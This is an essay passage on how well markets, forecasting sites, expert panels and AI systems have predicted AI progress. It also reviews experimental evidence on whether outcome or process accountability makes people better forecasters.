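| Cause | How to recognise it | Example from Cotra's record | What to do |
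| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong baseline | Correcting the starting figure removes much of the miss | Revenue in 2025 | Check the figure against a second source |
| Wrong trend | The starting figure was right, but growth was faster or slower | Time horizons in 2026 | Change the rate, or widen the range, on related questions |
| Wrong wording | Fair judges agree on the facts but not on the verdict | The mathematics paper | Score it both ways and rewrite it for next year |
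| Bad luck | The reasons still look sound, and misses are about as common as the probabilities implied | None clear yet | Leave the method alone |

The successes are worth sorting too, because a wrong baseline and a wrong trend can cancel out and produce a correct forecast. Grouping the errors by subject may also reveal a pattern. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who follow AI closely have a much better record on what it can do than on politics or culture. The State of AI Report scored 63% on research and 38% on geopolitics, though the geopolitics score comes from only four graded predictions.

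Bad luck is the most tempting explanation for missed forecasts, so it helps to decide beforehand how many misses it can explain. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent forecasts at 80% will miss three or more about a third of the time, but five or more only about 3% of the time. If five misses in one year all come from a single unexpected breakthrough, the forecaster should count them as one error and check whether next year's ranges allow for another such surprise.

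## How well do markets, forecasting sites and expert panels predict AI?

Ten forecasts a year are weak evidence of how well one person forecasts, even if they are carefully recorded. Prediction markets, forecasting sites and expert panels collect thousands of forecasts and combine them into one number, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasters. Markets give more weight to people who stake more money, Metaculus uses a formula, and surveys mostly report the median answer. These methods go wrong in different ways, particularly on questions about AI that won't be resolved for years.

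### How a trade moves a price

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance. On most real-money sites, buyers need somebody willing to sell at the price they offer. Sellers can be hard to find for obscure questions about AI, which may attract only one or two dozen traders. Many small markets therefore use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises the price of a contract as people buy it.

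The best-known version comes from the economist Robin Hanson. If the program has sold y contracts that pay out on "yes" and n that pay out on "no", it sets

price of "yes" = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Whoever funds the market chooses b, and a larger b means it takes more money to move the price. Suppose b is 100 and the price is 50%. A trader who believes the chance is 60% keeps buying "yes" until the price reaches 60%, which takes 40.5 contracts and costs $22.30. If the event happens, the contracts pay $40.50 and the trader makes $18.20; otherwise the trader loses the $22.30.

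Both amounts follow from the log score:

profit = b × ln(new price of what happened / old price of what happened)

Here 100 × ln(0.6/0.5) is 18.2, and 100 × ln(0.4/0.5) is −22.3. So the program pays traders for improving the market's log score and charges them for making it worse. Because the log score is proper, traders do best on average by moving the price to the probability they believe. A trader who believes the probability is 60% and stops buying at that price has an expected profit of $2. A trader with the same belief who keeps buying until the price reaches 70% has an expected loss of 24 cents. The funder can lose up to 100 × ln 2, or about $69, which is in effect the price of the forecast.

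### How accurate bettors gain influence

Traders also have to decide how much to stake. Kelly betting, named after the physicist John Kelly, is the rule that makes a bettor's money grow fastest in the long run. Someone who gives an event probability p, when the market price m is lower, stakes this share of their money on "yes":

share = (p − m) / (1 − m)

Suppose Ann and Ben have $100 each. Ann thinks an event has an 80% chance and Ben thinks 40%. At a price of 60%, Ann stakes half her money and buys 83 "yes" contracts at 60 cents. By the same rule, Ben stakes a third of his money and buys 83 "no" contracts at 40 cents. Their orders match, so 60% is the market price.

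| | Ann (80%) | Ben (40%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money at the start | $100 | $100 |
| If the event happens | $133 | $67 |
| If it doesn't | $50 | $150 |

Each person's money is multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened, divided by the probability the market gave it. Ann gave "yes" twice the probability Ben did, so if the event happens she ends up with twice his money, which is one bit of credit. If Ann then forecasts 80% on another question and Ben forecasts 40%, the price that balances their orders is 67%, the average of their forecasts weighted by money. An onlooker who initially trusted them equally and updated by Bayes' theorem would also give Ann's forecast twice the weight of Ben's.

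Real markets only roughly resemble this. Traders bring money they earned elsewhere, so a rich newcomer with no forecasting record can move a price. The weights also change only when questions settle, and AI questions settle slowly. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reports that Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions in 2019 and that 69 had settled unambiguously by June 2023. AI outcomes also tend to move together, so a trader who always expects fast progress will get rich in a fast year and have the most influence over prices when a slow year arrives.

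### Combining forecasts without money

Metaculus publishes a "Community Prediction", a median that takes account of when people forecast. For several years it also calculated a "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to people with better records and then moved the result away from 50%. Forecasters call this last step extremising. They do it because each person has only part of the available information, so a group whose members separately arrive at 70% may together have grounds for a higher probability. For example, raising the odds to the power of 1.5 turns 70% into 78%.

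Extremising helped on only some questions. Metaculus staff scored both methods on the site's settled AI questions, 64 yes-or-no and 88 numerical. They scored the numerical ones by averaging the Brier scores for every possible threshold.

| | Yes-or-no questions | Numerical questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| 50% on everything, or equal weight to every value | 0.25 | 0.172 |

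The more elaborate method did slightly worse on the numerical questions. A staff member explained in the comments that the community had been overconfident where it did worst, and that extremising increased this overconfidence.

The staff were responding to a claim that Metaculus was "near chance" on AI, based on a score of 0.237 from a smaller set of questions. Their reply is mostly convincing. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a Brier score above 0.207 on any question where the right probability is between about 30% and 70%. But always forecasting 50% is an easy baseline to beat. If 30% of the events happened, as in Brier's rain example, a forecaster who knew only that rate could score 0.21 by giving every event a 30% chance. The staff also simulated a perfectly calibrated community and found that it would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so 64 questions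 are too few to establish whether the real community was well calibrated.

### Why long-dated prices mislead

Prices of contracts that settle years from now tend to be too close to 50%, because traders' money is tied up until then. Suppose a contract settles in 2030 and the money could earn 4% a year elsewhere, or 17% over four years. If the price of an unlikely event is 10% and a trader thinks the true chance is 1%, they can buy "no" for 90 cents and expect to get back 99, a gain of 10%. They're better off leaving the money in the bank, so the price stays at 10% even if everybody knows it is too high. For the same reason, an event that everyone considers certain may trade at 85%. Some sites reduce the problem by paying interest on open positions.

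A real-money market may have mispriced P versus NP in November 2026, after Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge and its model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The price for an answer before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in a week. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that 5% had been too low, that the jump was an overreaction, and that the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 made no sense and were too low. Part of the reason may be that traders' money could be locked up longest in those later contracts.

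Traders using play money don't give up bank interest by holding a bet, but they have little reason to correct a mistake. On Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, traders at one point put the chance at 68% before 2032 and 66% before 2033. The second figure can't be lower than the first, because anything that happens before 2032 also happens before 2033. A trader could have bought "no" on the earlier date and "yes" on the later one for a total of 98, with a guaranteed payout of at least 100. Nobody had corrected the prices, perhaps because the guaranteed profit was only two units of play money and might take years to arrive.

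### The early record

Crowds still forecast fairly well overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on about a million settled questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. The records on AI alone are much smaller.

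In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the median answers for 32 narrow tasks. By his count, AI could do ten of them, and the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.19, only a little better than the 0.21 that someone would have scored by knowing that ten of the 32 would happen, but not which.

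Levermore then recalculated the score as if the researchers had expected everything 1.5 times sooner or 1.5 times later. Either change worsened it to about 0.26 or 0.27. Shuffling the dates among the tasks gave 0.31, so the researchers seem to have known something about both the overall pace and the order. Levermore acknowledges how much he relied on his own judgment, and his 90% range for the number of tasks done ran from 7 to 15. AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

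The survey also showed how much wording can matter. When the organisers asked for the date by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, the median answer was 40 years away, but when they asked how likely it was within 40 years, the median answer was 30%.

Paid forecasters did much worse in a 2021 contest to predict benchmark scores, organised by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley. They expected the best model to score about 13% by mid-2022 on MATH, the set of competition problems that Barnett later misjudged. It scored 50%. Their forecast for the multiple-choice exam MMLU was also about ten points too low, but they overestimated progress on making image recognition hard to fool.

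### 421 people on 2025

The survey for which Cotra recorded her 2025 forecasts had better questions than most, but its respondents were an unusual group. The organisers recruited them mostly through social media and a newsletter about AI. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in the field, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

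They predicted progress on benchmarks well. The last column divides actual progress by predicted progress, so 1 means the median forecast was exactly right.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual / predicted gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
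| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |

The RE-Bench result is less solid than it looks because it comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and newer models might have done better. On Cybench, most respondents who explained their forecasts hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. Since the question depended on published scores, it combined forecasts of what AI can do with forecasts of what companies will disclose.

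Respondents did worse on the danger levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. Their median forecasts were a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three rose, giving these forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could settle that question. On weapons, many respondents argued that AI would struggle to invent a truly new threat. They were probably right, but the level would also rise if AI gave meaningful help to people with basic training, and respondents underestimated how likely that was.

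The largest miss was on the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the result was $30.4 billion. Even people who expected AI to outdo them at everything within five years underestimated the growth. The outdated starting figure that misled Cotra explains only part of this. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion.

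But respondents overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%.

### Superforecasters against specialists

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in 2022, partly to see whether debate would change their minds. Its 172 questions covered AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 that have settled. Superforecasters and specialists had nearly the same accuracy overall, but not on AI. The organisers report the probability each group gave to the progress that AI then made:

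| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists scored about six bits better than the superforecasters on the log score for these four questions, but that lead is less impressive than it sounds because the same few years of improvement in language models produced all four outcomes. Specialists also expected more progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and there their forecasts were worse. They thought the cost of hydrogen made with renewable power would fall to $3.50 a kilogram by 2024. Superforecasters said $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air, the specialists'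 median forecast was 60 times too high and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. The AI specialists may have understood their subject better, or specialists may simply tend to be optimistic about their own field, and in AI the optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such methods. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat "no change", but the median didn't beat the trend.

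### An expert panel

The tournament's organisers now run a larger project that can reveal errors sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere who give forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The panel doesn't appear to have an overall accuracy score yet, but actual results have already exceeded some of its forecasts.

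In late 2025 the panel predicted the best score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years early. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, though not all the same one, and together they had solved three. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The experts' predictions were still too low, since the question settles on the best published score, but this may be partly because they overlooked how much the best score on 15 problems can vary by chance.

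In a similar case, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, which stood at 1.5 hours and which the median expert expected to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly 90% of the growth the median expert expected over eight months, measured in doublings, had therefore happened before the survey closed.

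The experts roughly extended the trend in their forecast for 2026, but they were mistaken about what came next. At the pace implied by that forecast, the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, yet the median expert expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028. They may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but the tournament's results suggest that departing from a trend is risky.

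The same survey contains the panel's dates for AGI, defined here as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 40% (80% of 50%), and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. Superforecasters gave a date of 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

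The panel had answered only one of these questions before. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its members rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of people stayed within one point of their first answer.

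### Ranges that are too narrow

Medians can't show whether people know how uncertain they are. In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning security researcher, asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For quantities, he asked for a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question asked what share of human contestants the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Carlini (2025) could tell before 2027 that at least half the respondents were wrong, because no possible answer fell inside more than half of their ranges.

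One question can't show that a person is badly calibrated, but Carlini saw the same overconfidence throughout the survey. Some people were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Another person gave a range of $2 billion to $20 trillion, which Carlini liked. Carlini thought an existing model could already beat half the field in some programming contests, so the few people who set their upper limit below that gave ranges that were already out of date.

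His readers weren't competing for anything, and some probably spent only a few seconds on each range, so professional forecasters might do better. But he found the same weakness that hurt Metaculus on numerical questions and Cotra on time horizons.

### What they expected of AI in mathematics

The AI results in mathematics in 2026 were the hardest test of these forecasts so far. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. On 6 October, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a known open problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, followed on 20 November.

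A year earlier, the expert panel had estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the institute announced the prizes. At that rate, the chance that anybody would solve another was about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The experts' near-term forecasts were therefore almost identical to estimates that ignore AI and use only the rate of past solutions, though probably few of the experts reasoned that way.

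The experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them gave a probability of at least 50% by 2030. Those with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems and might need a year or a year and a half. The problem was Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI solved about 20 months later. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

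Forecasting sites and markets were not much better:

- *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, which the user isinlor opened on Metaculus in 2020, stood at 38% in late 2025, with 230 forecasters.
- On Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, a handful of traders put 75% on no proof, 20% on people and AI together, and 3% on AI alone.
- Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that Metaculus had the Riemann hypothesis falling in 2035 only days before the announcement. A month earlier, Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

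The Metaculus date had been in the 2040s as recently as July, so the forecasters were moving in the right direction. Mowshowitz points out that many of them don't keep their numbers up to date, and that their real view was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. But OpenAI's October results, including one on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, had been public for six weeks, which suggests the forecasters were slow to react. The people who moved the P versus NP price from 5% to over 50% in a week reacted faster, though they may have overreacted.

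Some of these forecasts may still count as correct. Manifold's terms require a peer-reviewed proof in a prestigious journal. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians confirmed it within a day using several checking programs, but no referee will read it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute is withholding the prize until people understand the proof and broadly accept it. The institute's rules also require a two-year wait after publication, and many of the panel's low forecasters cited that wait as their reason for doubting the 2027 date. If the question depends on the award of a prize, their forecasts about the date could prove correct even though they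 were badly wrong about AI.

### Which way the errors run

Most of these groups underestimated what AI could do. But the 421 survey respondents, who already expected fast progress, were close on three of the five benchmarks and too high on one of those. The researchers in 2016 got the overall pace about right but were too optimistic about robots. Revenue forecasts have been too low, even among enthusiasts, and forecasts of public concern have been too high.

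The evidence probably exaggerates how often people underestimate AI. If someone predicts a score of 50% by the end of the year, a new model can show in February that the forecast was too low, whereas it takes until December to know that it was too high. So in a panel that is only a year old, underestimates show up before overestimates. The expert panel's misses on programming and time horizons were both underestimates of this kind. People also write more about surprising progress than about a benchmark that barely moved in a year.

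A forecaster who wants to correct for past errors should therefore do so separately for each subject. Moving every predicted date earlier would have made the 2016 researchers less accurate, and it would not help someone whose forecasts of public opinion are too high. On benchmarks and revenue, extending the recent trend has been hard to improve on. Where there is no trend, as with famous theorems, it may be better to give early dates more probability without moving the median much.

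### AI as a forecaster

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger noted that the statistician Nate Silver had expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen had expected one to two. Cowen was much closer, if Alexander is right that AI systems had caught up on traditional questions by 2026. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects that enthusiasts have oversold such results, and argues for combining superforecasters with AI. Its business is superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but its position is compatible with Alexander's.

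Someone who keeps a personal record of predictions can easily get an AI forecast to compare with their own on any question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI system, asked whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, read 16 websites in two minutes and gave a 7% chance after five. Most questions like that have no prediction market.

A rival's score also helps to separate skill from the difficulty of the questions. A Brier score of 0.20 could be excellent or poor, depending on how predictable the year was, but if the AI scored 0.17 on the same questions on the same dates, a better forecast was available. The comparison also works for single questions. If the forecaster says 80%, the AI says 60% and the event happens, the forecaster gains 0.4 bits on the AI. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster loses 1 bit. Forecasters should write down their own number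 before they look at the AI's, because otherwise their score will mostly reflect how much they trust it.

AI systems can also be badly wrong about AI. Shortly before the Riemann announcement, someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within about 40 days. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Under logarithmic scoring, its penalty was 11 bits, more than five bits larger than the penalty for a forecast of 2%. Claude later said its biggest mistake was failing to consider why anyone would ask about such a short period, since the question itself suggested that a proof might already exist.

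## Does being scored make people better forecasters?

A score shows forecasters how well they did, but finding out whether scoring makes them better takes an experiment in which researchers score some forecasters, leave others unscored and compare the two groups. The AI surveys and panels can't show this, because nobody knows how the same people would have forecast without a score.

Publishing a checkable forecast changes four things at once:

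- The forecaster expects someone to judge the result.
- They get feedback, because they learn what happened and how far off they were.
- They may have an incentive to be right, such as a bet, a prize or a place in a ranking.
- Other people can see the forecast, often with the forecaster's name on it.

Someone who scores their forecasts in a private spreadsheet gets feedback without an audience, while a television pundit has an audience but is rarely scored. If feedback alone improves forecasts, people could get the benefit without publishing anything.

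### Ten months of forecasts on world politics

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment of this kind, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, during the fourth season of a forecasting contest. Moore and colleagues analysed the first three years of the same contest. From August 2014 to June 2015, forecasters could answer 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June, and could change their probabilities until each question settled. The main comparisons cover 135 of the questions.

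Chang and colleagues randomly assigned 1,850 people to outcome, process, or hybrid accountability. They told the outcome group that only accuracy counted. They told the process group that only the quality of their reasoning counted, so bad luck on a question couldn't hurt their score. For the hybrid group, accuracy and reasoning quality counted equally. About a third of the forecasters worked alone, and the rest worked in teams of about 13. Another group, not included in the 1,850, faced no accountability.

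Under process accountability, forecasters were scored on their reasoning. Half of each person's process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating often and linking to sources. Forecasters knew roughly how this half worked but not which habits counted. For the other half, about eleven trained forecasters from outside the experiment rated each written explanation from one to five.

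| Group | Judged on | Feedback during the season | Brier score (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No accountability | Nothing | None | 0.41 |
| Process | Reasoning | A monthly process score, and which events had happened | 0.33 |
| Hybrid | Both equally | Both kinds of score | 0.30 |
| Outcome | Accuracy | An accuracy score as each question settled, and a rank | 0.28 |

These scores are for each group's average forecast, so they don't measure how well a typical member did. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.50 on this scale.

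Chang and colleagues conclude that outcome accountability improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability did, based on effect sizes, which measure each gap in standard deviations. The ratio is 1.6 when calculated from the Brier scores themselves, which were 0.13 better with outcome accountability than with no accountability, and 0.08 better with process accountability. Both calculations depend on the 0.41, the least secure number in the table.

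### What the unaccountable group lacked

The no-accountability group got no feedback from the organisers about their reasoning or accuracy. It therefore differed from the outcome group in at least two of the four things, the expectation of being judged and the feedback. The groups probably differed in incentive too, because a ranking gives people something to compete for. Separating these effects would require one group that expects a score at the end of the season but sees none before then, and another that sees its own scores and knows nobody else will.

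The two groups also differed in training, since the outcome group had about 15 minutes of it and the no-accountability group had none. To check whether this mattered, Chang and colleagues compared outcome-accountable people in the main experiment who had and hadn't been trained. The crowd forecast scored 0.28 with training and 0.27 without. Training therefore probably doesn't explain the gap, although the people in this check came from a different pool.

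How people ended up in the no-accountability group is less clear, because Chang and colleagues describe it in two ways. In one passage, they say they recruited people through media coverage of earlier seasons, put them on a separate website and randomly assigned them there to outcome accountability or none. Elsewhere they state twice that assignment to the no-accountability group was not random, and they warn that the people in this comparison "were not well matched".

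The most likely explanation is that people on the separate website were randomly assigned to be held accountable or not, but people were not randomly assigned to that website or the main experiment. This fits the scores of the two trained outcome-accountable groups. One scored 0.282 and is compared with the no-accountability group's 0.411, and the other scored 0.277 in the main experiment. But the explanation may be wrong, because the warning about poor matching appears in the passage that compares 0.41 with 0.28.

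If it is right, the 0.13 gap is a fair measure of the combined effect of accountability, feedback and a little training; otherwise, the gap may also reflect differences between the people in the two groups. Either way, the 0.41 is a poor baseline for the process and hybrid groups, because their members had to complete psychological and political knowledge tests to enter, and 39% of the people in the main experiment had taken part the season before.

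Some of the gap may also come from outdated forecasts rather than poor judgment. The contest scored every forecaster on every day a question was open, and a forecast stood until the forecaster changed it. People who expect no score have less reason to update, so their crowd forecast could become outdated even if each member judged the question well on the day they answered. Chang and colleagues don't report how often the no-accountability group updated or how many people were in it.

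The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that people who expect to be scored and keep receiving scores produce better crowd forecasts than people who do neither. It can't show whether expecting the scores or receiving them helped.

### Judged on accuracy or on reasoning

The comparison between outcome and process accountability is sounder, because Chang and colleagues assigned everyone in those two groups at random. But the groups also received different feedback. The outcome group saw a new accuracy score about three times a month. The process group learned which events had happened, but got a detailed breakdown of their Brier scores only after the season ended. Some of the outcome group's advantage may therefore come from better feedback.

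The instructions to process-accountable forecasters may also have been inconsistent. The study's *Supplementary Examples and Analyses* reprints a letter to them that begins with the statement that they "will be judged on the accuracy of your forecasts (outcome)" and then explains their process scores. This may be an error in the reprint. If the letter went out in that form, some of them may have been unsure what they were aiming for, although their training had explained it.

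Among individual forecasters, those held accountable for their process had slightly worse Brier scores than those held accountable for outcomes, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Those under hybrid accountability did about as well as the outcome group. In the supplement's analysis, being in the process group worsened a person's accuracy by about 0.10 standard deviations, and working in a team improved it by about the same amount. Those two factors, together with how often people said they had applied their training, explained only 5% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters.

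Chang and colleagues also found that the outcome group's lead grew over the season. Individuals in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones. For crowd forecasts, the evidence of a growing lead depends on the score. When Chang and colleagues used the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, the outcome group's lead over both other groups clearly grew. With the Brier score, its lead over the process group grew only a little, and its lead over the hybrid group didn't grow. The unsquared gap rewards exaggeration, so the stronger result may be partly due to the outcome group becoming bolder.

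For all of these results, Chang and colleagues report only accuracy, not calibration. They suggest that future experiments could give forecasters feedback on their calibration.

### Who learns from the explanations?

Process accountability had a different benefit: it helped other people. The outside forecasters who rated the explanations were also making their own forecasts, which they could change after reading an explanation. In an example from the supplement, one forecaster put the chance of a no-fly zone over Syria at 15% and listed the military, economic and political obstacles. A reader then lowered their own forecast from 30% to 15%, and the no-fly zone did not happen.

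Readers changed their forecasts after 10.6% of the explanations they saw from the process group, 9.9% from the hybrid group and 8.2% from the outcome group. About 85% of the changes were improvements, and the average improvement was similar for all three. The process group's explanations therefore led to about 90 better forecasts per thousand explanations read, and the outcome group's to about 70.

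Readers also rated the process group's explanations as more useful, but the difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for length and use of concepts from the training. So process accountability seems to have made people write more, and more methodically, without giving them better insight into the questions.

The hybrid group is probably the best example for someone who publishes forecasts. Its members were about as accurate as those judged on accuracy alone, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as the process group's. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil also gave both numbers and reasons in their dialogue, although nobody scored the reasons.

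### Why laboratory studies favoured process

These results surprised many psychologists because earlier experiments had mostly found the opposite. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed a large literature on when accountability reduces biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) summarises that work and later studies as showing that people did better when they had to explain how they reached a judgment than when they had to answer for the result. For example, they were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing project, and in a 1996 experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates they gave better-calibrated probabilities.

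The usual explanation is that outcome accountability adds pressure without guidance. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. But in a later experiment, people under the two kinds of accountability reported similar levels of stress, according to *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's doctoral thesis on accountability experiments.

The kind of task may matter more. In one laboratory task, people predict how popular a phone will be from its colour, size, shape and keyboard. Popularity is a fixed sum of points for each feature, plus random noise. A person who works methodically will come close to finding this rule, while one who reacts to every surprising result will mostly be reacting to noise. Patil and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people were given a simple rule for a task with some randomness in it. Those who had to answer for their accuracy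 were less likely to follow the rule because they were looking for something better, which is a mistake if the rule is already the best one available.

World politics has no fixed rule of this kind. A guideline that worked last year may fail this year, and surprising results may be the first sign. Someone judged on accuracy then has a reason to drop the guideline, while someone judged on reasoning can keep following it and still get a good score. Laboratory studies also usually lasted a single session, so people judged on accuracy had little time to learn from their results. In the contest, forecasters judged on accuracy had ten months, and their advantage appeared on the later questions.

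This is plausible, but Chang and colleagues didn't test it directly because they had no stable task for comparison. They had also expected process accountability to do better at first, but the two groups were about equal on the early questions. The laboratory experiments differed from the contest in other ways. Patil and colleagues point out that process-accountable people in those experiments often had to guess what the judge wanted, which encourages people to think of every objection. Real organisations usually publish their standards, so people can simply meet them. Participants in the process conditions also tended to be interviewed about their thinking, which may have made them feel that the researchers valued their views.

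The older effect may also be smaller than it first seemed. Sluga repeated the phone experiment and found about half the original advantage for process accountability, and the evidence for it was much less certain. Process and outcome accountability led to similar calibration. Sluga adds that there are almost no independent replications in this field, and that a recent attempt to reproduce the finding about failing projects did not succeed.

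Having to explain their judgments may not make people more accurate when they already get good feedback. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen asked 144 people to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. Everyone saw the correct answer after each of 250 practice trials and could earn a bonus for accuracy. One group also had to justify 20 of their estimates, at random moments, well enough for another person to reproduce them. Over the practice trials, that group's typical error fell from 10.4 to 5.5 points on a 50-point scale, while the typical error in a group that only made estimates fell from 9.5 to 5.1.

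A second experiment with 110 people and a simpler rule gave the same result. Having to justify an estimate made people less confident in it, but no more accurate. This study separates the effect of expecting to be judged from the effect of getting feedback better than the others do, because everyone got the same feedback. However, the incentives differed slightly. Everyone could earn the accuracy bonus, but in the first experiment people who justified their estimates could also win a €50 voucher, and their odds were better the more closely another person could reproduce their estimates.

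### Feedback, practice and an hour of training

Errors roughly halved in every group in the bug experiments. This is weaker evidence for feedback than the drop suggests, because people were told the right answer within seconds, hundreds of times, on a task whose rule stayed the same.

Feedback can improve calibration, at least on the kind of question people practiced. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people make 200 probability judgments in each of eleven sessions, with detailed feedback after each session. Calibration improved considerably, but nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others. This suggests that people can quickly learn how sure to be before saying 70% on one kind of question, but may have to learn it again for another.

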